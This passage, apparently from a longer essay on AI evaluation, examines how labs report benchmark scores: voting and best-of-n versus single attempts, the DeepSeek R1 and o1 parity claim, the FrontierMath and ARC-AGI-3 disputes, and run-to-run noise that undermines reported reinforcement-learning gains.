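OpenAI raised o1's score from 83% to 93% by using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts per problem. This best-of-*n* score is a more demanding result than R1's pass@64, because the scoring function had to select an answer without access to the correct one. The extra attempts still affected how people understood o1. On a 15-question AIME paper, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers with one attempt per problem, 12.5 with the vote and 13.9 with the ranking. OpenAI opened its announcement by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, which it based on the 13.9 average, although the students had one attempt each.

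Voting helps much less on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%, but lowered its score on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%. The weaker o1-preview gained five points from voting and finished at 78.3%, slightly ahead of o1. Voting probably helps less when a model has learned something wrong, because it then makes the same mistake on most attempts. Multiple choice makes this worse because wrong answers are split among only three options, whereas on the AIME they can be any of hundreds of numbers.

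Comparing scores from different measures can be badly misleading, as the distilled models show. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 points below the 32-billion-parameter one on single attempts, but the two tied on majority vote. The smaller model's majority-vote score, 83.3%, was also higher than R1's pass@1, so a chart comparing those two numbers would rank it above the far larger model that produced its training data.

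### The Grok 3 charts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a real chart of this kind in February 2025, when it launched Grok 3, a model with a reasoning mode. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, whose problems had come out seven days earlier, and attributed the score to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The charts also marked the single-attempt scores, with a lighter area on top for the gain from voting.

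Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores behind the dispute. On single attempts, xAI's Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%. When the answer was chosen by a vote across 64 attempts, they scored 93.3% and 90.8%. An OpenAI employee pointed out on X that the comparison score for OpenAI's o3-mini, 86.6% at its high setting, was a single-attempt score from MathArena, a site that tests models on new competitions. OpenAI's model ranks first and Grok 3 last when all three get one attempt, but the order reverses when only the Grok models get a vote.

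Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. He had a point, since OpenAI's o1 announcement had used shaded bars for votes among 64 attempts, and its comparison with human students relied on 1,000 attempts. However, that announcement gave both measures for GPT-4o as well as for o1, so readers could compare the two models on the same measure. Data Phoenix adds that when OpenAI later mixed the measures, it compared the older o1's score from a vote with o3-mini's score from one attempt, and o3-mini still did better. A comparison is more convincing when the advantage goes to the model expected to lose, but xAI gave it to the models it was promoting.

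Other critics differed in how harshly they judged this. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Grok Grok* that the light blue area was not a fair comparison with the other models, and that xAI was "more or less cheating" but not lying. Nathan Lambert was milder in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, asking what the shaded regions stood for and noting that without exact details nobody could tell how much computation each score had taken. Some people in the argument on X went further and said that no comparison is fair unless the models have the same compute budget.

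Mowshowitz's verdict seems about right. Solving 28 of 30 new problems by majority vote was a strong result, and xAI labelled it as a majority-vote score. But it was not evidence that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini at mathematics, and o3-mini had better published numbers for a single attempt at a question.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, a few days after Grok 3. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic calls a longer chain of thought "serial" test-time compute and many independent attempts "parallel" test-time compute. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the logarithm of serial compute, as o1's had.

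The best-known score from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.8% on GPQA, used parallel compute. The model reached it with the computation of 256 attempts, a learned scoring model to choose between the answers, and up to 64,000 thinking tokens. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3% normally and 80.0% with extra compute, according to the magazine R&D World. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes the same method for AIME, with 256 responses and a scoring model.

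Customers could not buy parallel scaling, which Anthropic said "isn't available in our newly-deployed model". The company defended the work as research into future methods of a kind that other developers had already reported. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it also said it had optimised the model somewhat less for competition problems and more for the tasks businesses use models for. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), thought Anthropic had made its position very clear.

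News coverage repeated the score more reliably than its qualifications. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news summary, described Anthropic's parallel method as a majority vote, although the 84.8% came from the scoring model. It then compared that figure with 84.6% for Grok 3, from a vote among 64 answers, and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort. The summary labeled each score, but readers could not tell from the scores which model was better.

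Google took a different approach a month later, stating in *Gemini 2.5* that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on GPQA and AIME 2025 "without test-time techniques that increase cost, like majority voting". The model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, specifies that all Gemini scores were pass@1 with default sampling settings unless otherwise noted. A later methodology note from Google DeepMind defined a "single attempt" as one with no voting or parallel compute, and "multiple attempts" as allowing the tester to select among candidate answers. It also said that Google averaged several trials on the smaller benchmarks.

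The table puts the GPQA scores together. Vals AI is a company that tests models independently.

| Model | GPQA score | How the tester got it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 84.8% | Scoring model, with the compute of 256 attempts |
| Grok 3 | 84.6% | Vote of 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | Single attempt |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Vals AI) | 75.3% | Thinking mode on, no parallel method stated |
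| R1 | 71.5% | Average of 64 single attempts |

R&D World listed GPQA among the areas where a competitor had done better than Gemini, because Claude scored 84.8 and Gemini 84.0. It mentioned the difference in attempts, but its conclusion is hard to defend because Claude's 0.8-point lead took the equivalent of 256 attempts. The score from Vals AI (2025) is a better guide to how Claude did without the extra attempts, though Vals AI set its own token limits, which may account for some of the gap of nearly ten points.

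Google's policy was clearer, but it also suited Google, since Gemini led on the measure Google chose. A more serious weakness is that the policy does not control for the length of the chains of thought, so two scores labelled pass@1 can differ by a factor of ten in the compute used to produce them.

Some later products make it harder to define a single attempt. Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. With tools such as web search and code execution, it scored 38.6%, and a version called Grok 4 Heavy, in which several AI agents work on each problem, scored 44.4%. A user of Grok 4 Heavy asks once and gets one answer, but the system makes several attempts to produce it.

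### Choosing a measure

A person choosing a model needs to know the pass@1 score of the product on sale, at its normal settings, and the price per question. If the product runs several attempts internally, as Grok 4 Heavy does, both the score and the price should include them. Anthropic's 84.8% is not relevant to this choice because no customer could get it, and xAI's 93.3% is relevant only to a user willing to ask each question 64 times and take the most common answer.

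A government or company that wants to know what a system can do, however much computation it uses, should look at cons@*k* or best-of-*n*. Both are real results, since the system has to commit to an answer without seeing the solution. Reports of these scores should include the number of attempts, the selection rule and the number of tokens. Voting suits tests like the AIME, where two correct answers are always the same number. It is of little use for essays or long programs, where no two attempts match, so those need a rule that can judge quality. Even on GPQA, Anthropic found that selecting answers with its scoring model kept improving results after majority voting had levelled off.

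pass@*k* is about what a model can ever produce. As Interconnects points out about Anthropic's graph, the pass@*N* line "is not an actual evaluation result". It records whether a correct answer appeared somewhere, and somebody who already knew the answer had to find it. pass@*k* becomes achievable in practice only when a reliable checker exists, for example a program that verifies formal proofs.

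Pass@*k* is also very easy to score well on when *k* is large. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of getting credit for it at pass@64. On a four-option test such as GPQA, blind guessing would score 99% (1 − 0.75¹⁶) at pass@16. Even so, researchers have used pass@*k* on problems that are hard to guess as evidence about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities.

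No one can answer all of these questions from a single score, and some evaluators now want to replace it with a curve showing how scores change with the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven hard benchmarks. They gave the models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several tests, including a set of research-level mathematics problems, kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress. The mathematics test had only 12 problems, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the general pattern was the same in several fields.

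McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of compute and comparing models at equal budgets. They also ask evaluators to state their protocol, including whether they tell the model if a submission was right. In one version of their experiment, the model received this feedback and the run stopped at the first correct answer. This resembles pass@*k*, except that the model can use each failure to choose its next attempt. In the other version, the model received only the message "Your answer has been saved" and had to assess its own answers, as it normally does when a user asks a question whose answer nobody has checked.

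## Matching a rival's score

Two scores can use the same measure, such as pass@1, and still come from quite different tests. DeepSeek's claim that R1 performed "on par" with o1 depends on a table in *DeepSeek-R1* that compares R1's results with those of other models. Eleven of the table's 21 rows include a figure for the December 2024 version of o1. These figures are all percentages except the Codeforces rating.

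| Test | o1 | R1 | R1 minus o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4 | 65.9 | +2.5 |
| DROP (questions about a passage of text) | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 97.3 | +0.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9 | 49.2 | +0.3 |
| Codeforces (share of human contestants beaten) | 96.6 | 96.3 | −0.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2061 | 2029 | −32 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) | 91.8 | 90.8 | −1.0 |
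| GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 | −4.2 |
| Aider (code editing) | 61.7 | 53.3 | −8.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 | −16.9 |

o1 leads on six of the 11 figures and R1 on five. Codeforces supplies two of o1's six, because DeepSeek reports the result in two forms. If Codeforces counts once, each model leads on five of ten tests.

A count of wins leaves out the margins, which favour o1. R1's largest lead is 2.5 points, while o1 leads by more than that on GPQA Diamond, Aider and SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, R1 also did worse than the chat model GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. The close results are mostly in mathematics and contest programming.

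The AIME scores differ by 0.6 points, which is 0.18 of a problem on a 30-problem test, or 11 to 12 extra correct answers in R1's 1,920 attempts. The January version of DeepSeek's paper described R1 as "slightly surpassing" o1 on this test, but the gap is too small to support that claim.

DeepSeek prints results in bold if a t-test finds them statistically significant at the 1% level, including o1's 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. A t-test estimates how often random variation alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed, so it requires a measure of how much the results vary. DeepSeek had 64 attempts per question from R1, but only a published percentage for o1. If DeepSeek treated that percentage as exact, the calculation left out o1's own variation, and the test would find differences significant too easily.

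### The argument for parity

These figures show that R1 matches o1 only if DeepSeek and OpenAI each measured their own model correctly and used similar evaluation setups. The tests must also be a fair selection, and the remaining differences must be too small to matter.

There is little reason to doubt DeepSeek's measurements of R1. The company described its sampling settings, averaged many attempts per problem and released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat the tests. Inflating the scores would therefore have been a considerable risk.

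DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports instead of testing the model itself, explaining that OpenAI's service was hard to access from mainland China. Cost was probably not the obstacle. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. If o1 generated about as many tokens per problem as R1 did on the 2024 competitions, 64 attempts at all 30 AIME problems would have cost about $1,000.

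OpenAI had every reason to show o1 at its best, so any bias in the OpenAI figures that DeepSeek quoted should make parity harder for R1 to reach. But the figures have to be for the right model and the right problems, and the LiveCodeBench score may not be. In January, DeepSeek reported a score of 63.4% for the September 2024 version of o1, and its comparison table gives the December version the same score. Between those two versions, o1's AIME score rose from 74.4% to 79.2% and its Codeforces rating from 1843 to 2061, so an unchanged LiveCodeBench score would be a little surprising. DeepSeek also tested R1 on problems dated up to January 2025, and a report that OpenAI published in December could not have covered the latest of these. R1's largest lead, on LiveCodeBench, may therefore come from a comparison with an older version of o1 or with results on different problems.

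The setups differed, as DeepSeek chose the token limit and sampling settings for R1 and OpenAI chose its own prompts and limits for o1. The difference probably had a modest effect on the AIME scores, because both companies used the same 30 problems and the marking leaves no room for judgement. DeepSeek's token limit could only have lowered R1's score. In SWE-bench Verified, the model works inside additional software, which can affect the result much more, so a gap of 0.3 points is hardly informative.

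Epoch AI also counted six wins to five, and thought this was about as close as one could expect. But it suspected that o1 was still somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish favourable results for their own models. They can do this without being dishonest, since they decide which tests to report, which settings to use and which version of the model to release, and can easily prefer whatever looks best at each step.

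DeepSeek's table is some evidence against a strong form of this bias, since it includes three clear losses for R1. DeepSeek also had less room to choose tests, because it could compare the models only where someone had published a score for o1. But DeepSeek published last, so it knew the scores R1 had to match while it could still train the model further.

Ten rows have no score for o1, so we can't use them to judge whether R1 matched it. They still add to the impression of a strong result, because R1 beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on nine of them.

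Nobody set in advance how small a difference in scores would count as a match. With a margin of three points, R1 matches o1 on seven of the ten tests and falls short on GPQA Diamond, Aider and SimpleQA. With a margin of one point, it matches o1 on five, beats it on two and loses on three. Epoch AI expected the two models to be comparable for most uses. Because o1 cost about 27 times as much per output token, many users would have accepted a somewhat weaker model anyway.

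On this evidence, R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and probably in contest programming, but not in factual recall or code editing, so the headline of DeepSeek's release note was too broad. o1 was also no longer OpenAI's best model when R1 came out, because the company had announced its successor, o3, a month earlier.

### Outside checks on R1

DeepSeek ran the tests behind R1's figures in the table and quoted OpenAI's own figures for o1. Each company had an interest in the result of its own test. In an independent rerun, an outsider tests the model again and controls the setup. Journal peer reviewers are also outsiders, but they mainly judge whether a paper's methods and evidence support its claims.

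R1's benchmark tests are unusually easy to repeat, because independent testers can download the model DeepSeek released and run it on their own machines. Testers of o1 have to use OpenAI's service, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model. Repeating R1's training is much harder, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

The closest thing to an outside test of R1 and o1 in DeepSeek's paper is a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a request, two models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before seeing the models' names. The site converts the votes into ratings with a method adapted from chess. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google in a version of the ranking that corrects for style, such as length and formatting.

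Chatbot Arena avoids the main weakness of DeepSeek's table, since both models compete under the same rules and voters don't know which is which. But the votes measure which response people preferred, and most voters cannot check a difficult proof or program. Four days is also a short time to collect votes. The ranking supports the view that R1 was competitive with o1 as a general assistant, but it does not verify R1's AIME score.

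Nature's reviewers examined the paper between January and September 2025. DeepSeek let outside scientists probe its models to see whether the results held up, which Science News called rare for an AI company. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer and machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by toning down language that likened the model to a person and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used for training.

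The resulting Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), is much fuller than the January version, whose only appendix listed the contributors. It has a long supplement, and the revised text describes the training steps, the test settings and the intermediate versions of R1. It also includes a safety report and, for the first time, a cost for the additional training. The abstract no longer mentions o1.

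R1's scores on the main tests did not change, but R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% in the January paper to 77.9% in the revised paper, probably because of longer training. Epoch AI worked out from the graphs in the January paper that DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero for about 8,000 steps, whereas the revised paper describes the full run of 10,400.

o1's column still consists of quoted figures. The review made DeepSeek's methods much easier to examine, but it did not lead to a new comparison of R1 and o1 in a single setup. Some critics wanted more from it. The author of *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* wrote a commentary for the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, which objected that DeepSeek had disclosed too little about its training data and that others would struggle to reproduce the work. That is a fair complaint about the training, though a weaker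 one about the scores, which anyone can test with the published weights.

### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known independent rerun of 2025 was of OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, it reported that o3 could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark a month earlier. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and a single problem can take an expert hours or days.

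Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025. In Epoch AI's test, o3 solved about 10% of the problems.

OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the company's December results also contained a lower score, which agreed with Epoch AI's. The 25% was the highest score OpenAI claimed, and it was the one people remembered. Both figures could be accurate, because the two tests differed in several ways:

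| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About 25% at most | About 10% |
| Model | o3 as announced | o3 as released, which OpenAI had "tuned for speed" |
| Compute and software | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Probably the 180 in the November 2024 set | 290 from the February 2025 set |

The remark about speed comes from Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. It suggests that the model released to customers was not quite the same as the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI suggested the other differences as possible explanations but could not say how much each had contributed.

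Ten per cent of 290 problems is 29, and 25% of the older 180 is 45. The 290 were left from a collection of 300 after Epoch AI published ten as examples. If that collection included all 180 older problems, and all 29 solved problems were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set. If the ten published problems were also in the older set and o3 could solve them all, the score would rise to 22%. That is still below 25%, so the change of problems can hardly explain the whole gap, and a good part of it must come from the model, the compute or the software.

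OpenAI's role in the benchmark made the dispute worse. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and had asked for it before launching the benchmark, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors and that its first disclosure had left out OpenAI's ownership and access.

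Because OpenAI had access to the solutions, it could have trained on them or tuned its model towards them. That is a good reason to distrust a benchmark result from the company that owns the benchmark, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did either. A model that had memorised most of the solutions should have scored far above 10% in Epoch AI's test. The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a better check, because a model trained on or tuned towards the other solutions would probably do noticeably worse on those 50.

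Epoch AI also had a conflict of interest, since OpenAI was its client and had commissioned further problems. It still published the lower score, as its agreement with OpenAI allowed. The agreement also bars it from sharing the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, so other institutes cannot simply repeat the test. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carried a notice that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

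R1's weights are public, so anyone who gets a lower score for it than DeepSeek did can rule out a change of model and look for the cause in the setup or the benchmark problems.

### ARC-AGI-3

In the o3 dispute, the model, the compute, the software and the problems may all have changed together. In a later case, involving ARC-AGI-3, only the setup changed. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by making moves. People can solve all the games.

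ARC Prize now runs models in two setups, which it calls harnesses and describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, every company's model works through the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features a company built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden chain of thought from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when that record gets too long.

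The adapted setup followed a public disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI responded with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which it used its own interface with the two memory features switched on and argued that a benchmark always tests a model together with the technology around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

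The choice of setup made a large difference for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, whose best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize published both scores the same day.

ARC Prize paid about $19,000 for the 99.9% run and $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so the higher score did not come from spending more, as gains from majority voting do. On games that the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. Scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the model's effort setting, while those in the adapted setup never fell below 96.7%. A model apparently wastes much of its effort when it has to reconstruct its reasoning at each move.

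Differences in setup are unlikely to matter this much for R1 and o1 on AIME, because a model answers each problem in a single response and has nothing to carry over between turns. The risk is greater in tests where a model takes many steps and relies on outside software to track them.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, dated 17 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% in the standard setup and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads there.

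| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model is ahead of Anthropic's by two points in one column and behind by 11 in the other. A customer who will use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's memory features has good reason to use the adapted score, because it measures the product as sold. The standard score is better for comparing the models through an identical interface, although an interface that discards reasoning may handicap some models more than others.

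Comparing scores from different setups also exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's list shows OpenAI's models going from 7.8% in July to 99.95% in September, but the July score comes from the standard setup and the September score from the adapted one. In the standard setup alone, their score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

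## Gains, noise and weak baselines

In the months after R1's release, many research groups trained small open models further with reinforcement learning and reported rises of several points on tests such as the AIME. A rise counts as a gain only if it is larger than chance would produce and the researchers tested the baseline (the original model) as fairly as the trained one. Researchers who repeated the tests in 2025 found that many reported rises failed at least one of these conditions.

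### Chance on a 30-problem test

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two ways chance affects a score, prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between runs on the same problems. Data noise arises because a test contains only a few of the problems that could have been chosen. A model might score higher or lower on another year's AIME, even if it always gave the same answer to the same problem.

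The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the score a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it from the two kinds of noise. For *n* problems with *K* attempts at each,

standard error = √((B + W ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

Here B is the variance of the model's success rate across problems, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. Extra attempts shrink only the W term. With one attempt per problem, B + W equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a model with score *p*. A score of 80% on 30 problems therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7.3 points, which is about two AIME problems at 3.3 points each.

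DeepSeek made 64 attempts per problem, which nearly removed the prediction noise from R1's score of 79.8% but left the data noise. R1 solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once and averaged about 89% on those. If its success rate was exactly 89% on each of the 27, then B is 0.071, W is 0.090, and the standard error with 64 attempts is 4.9 points. More attempts would hardly lower it. If the success rate varied among the 27 problems, as it surely did, B is larger and the standard error is between 4.9 and 7.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval for R1's score extends at least ten points each way. These figures are rough because the formula works best for large tests.

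Treating R1's 1,920 attempts as independent observations is a mistake because it gives a standard error of 0.9 points, less than a fifth of the true value. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, recommends resampling whole questions instead of single answers. Errors of this kind seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another researcher found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

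The 30 problems in AIME 2024 matter as evidence of R1's ability in mathematics, and hardly anyone cares whether it can solve those particular ones. The wider set of possible problems is therefore relevant, even though every model faces the same 30. Wang accepts that the wider set can be ignored when people care about the particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

Using the same problems makes it easier to compare two models, because the same ones are usually hard for both and some of the data noise cancels out. Wang gives the example of a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. If researchers compare only the overall scores from one run of each model, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many attempts can lower that to 2 to 4 points.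 DeepSeek couldn't do this for R1 and o1 because it had only OpenAI's overall percentage for o1.

### The Sober Look study

The most thorough re-test was *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, published in April 2025 by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues in Tübingen and Cambridge. They first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They used nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. Two were DeepSeek's own distilled models, five were versions of the smaller of those two with added reinforcement learning, and the other two were trained on R1's written reasoning.

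The researchers ran each model 20 times with different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. A single model's pass@1 scores differed between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 points on AMC 2023, an easier competition set of 40 problems.

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe a spread of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but it must be the distance between the best and worst runs. With independent attempts at 30 problems, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(0.25 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points, and the standard deviations they report for AIME 2024 are below 9. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 15 points, which is consistent with the spread they describe.

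A single run of a small model on the AIME is therefore nearly useless for detecting an improvement of a few points. Hochlehnert and colleagues propose averaging at least ten runs on small tests. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points from run to run, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

They then varied the evaluation setup:

| What they changed | Effect on scores |
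|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, the share of total probability from which the model samples | Up to 8 points |
| Computer hardware, across five clusters | Up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 for a 7-billion one, on AIME 2024 |
| Testing software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another, on AIME 2024 |
| Token limit | Large losses when the limit cut answers short |
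| Prompt format | Best results with a mathematics prompt in the model's own chat template, worse without a template |

Higher temperatures tended to give higher but less stable scores. The hardware effect is more surprising, since the model and settings were the same. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which is enough to change a long answer. Some of the 8-point difference was probably chance, because with the variation between seeds that the study measured, five averages of ten runs each could easily differ by about 4 points.

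These effects matter because developers tested their models in very different ways. For their published AIME scores, they used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and between 1 and 64 attempts per problem. One group allowed only 3,000 tokens per answer, while most others allowed 32,768.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues next tested a longer list of models in one standard setup, with ten runs for each AIME and three for MATH-500. The table shows some of their results as average percentages, with the standard deviation between runs. The first model in each group is the baseline for the others.

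| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | None | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
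| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | None | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | None | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| s1.1 | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 ± 0.6 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

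Most of the models in the first group did not improve convincingly on the distilled model they started from. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant difference. They judged that only DeepScaleR had made robust gains across the tests. It beat the baseline by about 8 points on the AIME from both years, more than three times the standard error implied by the variation between runs.

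By the same calculation, STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, which looks significant, but Hochlehnert and colleagues grouped STILL-3 with the models that had not improved. A later re-test by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, supports that grouping. With 32 attempts per problem, STILL-3 was only 0.3 points ahead of the distilled model, while DeepScaleR was still 7 points ahead. Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, slightly below the distilled model, although its developers had reported 46.7%.

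The models in the second group, which started from a base model, did gain from reinforcement learning. Oat-Zero and LIMR beat their baseline by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored higher, at 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, was the only reinforcement-learning model that beat the instruction-tuned version by a wide margin on nearly every test.

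The gains of Oat-Zero and LIMR on AIME 2024 also disappeared on AIME 2025. LIMR scored 10 points above its baseline on the 2024 test and about 1 point below it on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training or the developers' choices fit the older test too closely. Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

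AIME 2025 was harder for nearly all the models, so a lower score that year is not itself a sign of overfitting. The distilled model in the first group dropped by 6 points without any further training. Whether a model kept its lead over its baseline is more informative. OpenThinker led by about 18 points in both years, and s1.1's lead grew from 7 to 14 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on reasoning from a larger model generalised better than reinforcement learning. That is a fair summary of these models, but they don't allow a fair comparison of the methods because their starting points and training differed. OpenThinker and s1.1 started from a chat model that scored 12% on AIME 2024 and learned from the answers of the much stronger R1. The reinforcement-learning models in the first group had already learned from R1 and started at 29%, and their further gains had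 to come without a stronger model's answers.

Their verdict that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning were "still lacking" was also soon out of date. In the re-test by Tu and colleagues, version 2 of Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning model scored 51.8% on AIME 2024, against 31.2% for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 32.9% against 24.1% on AIME 2025. At 7 billion parameters, Skywork-OR1 scored 66.9% on AIME 2024, against 53.2% for the distilled model, and 51.2% against 39.0% on AIME 2025. These differences are much larger than the noise between runs. Some developers had understated their results. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% on AMC 2023 for the first Nemotron-Research-Reasoning model, whose developers had reported 79.3%.

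### Weak baselines

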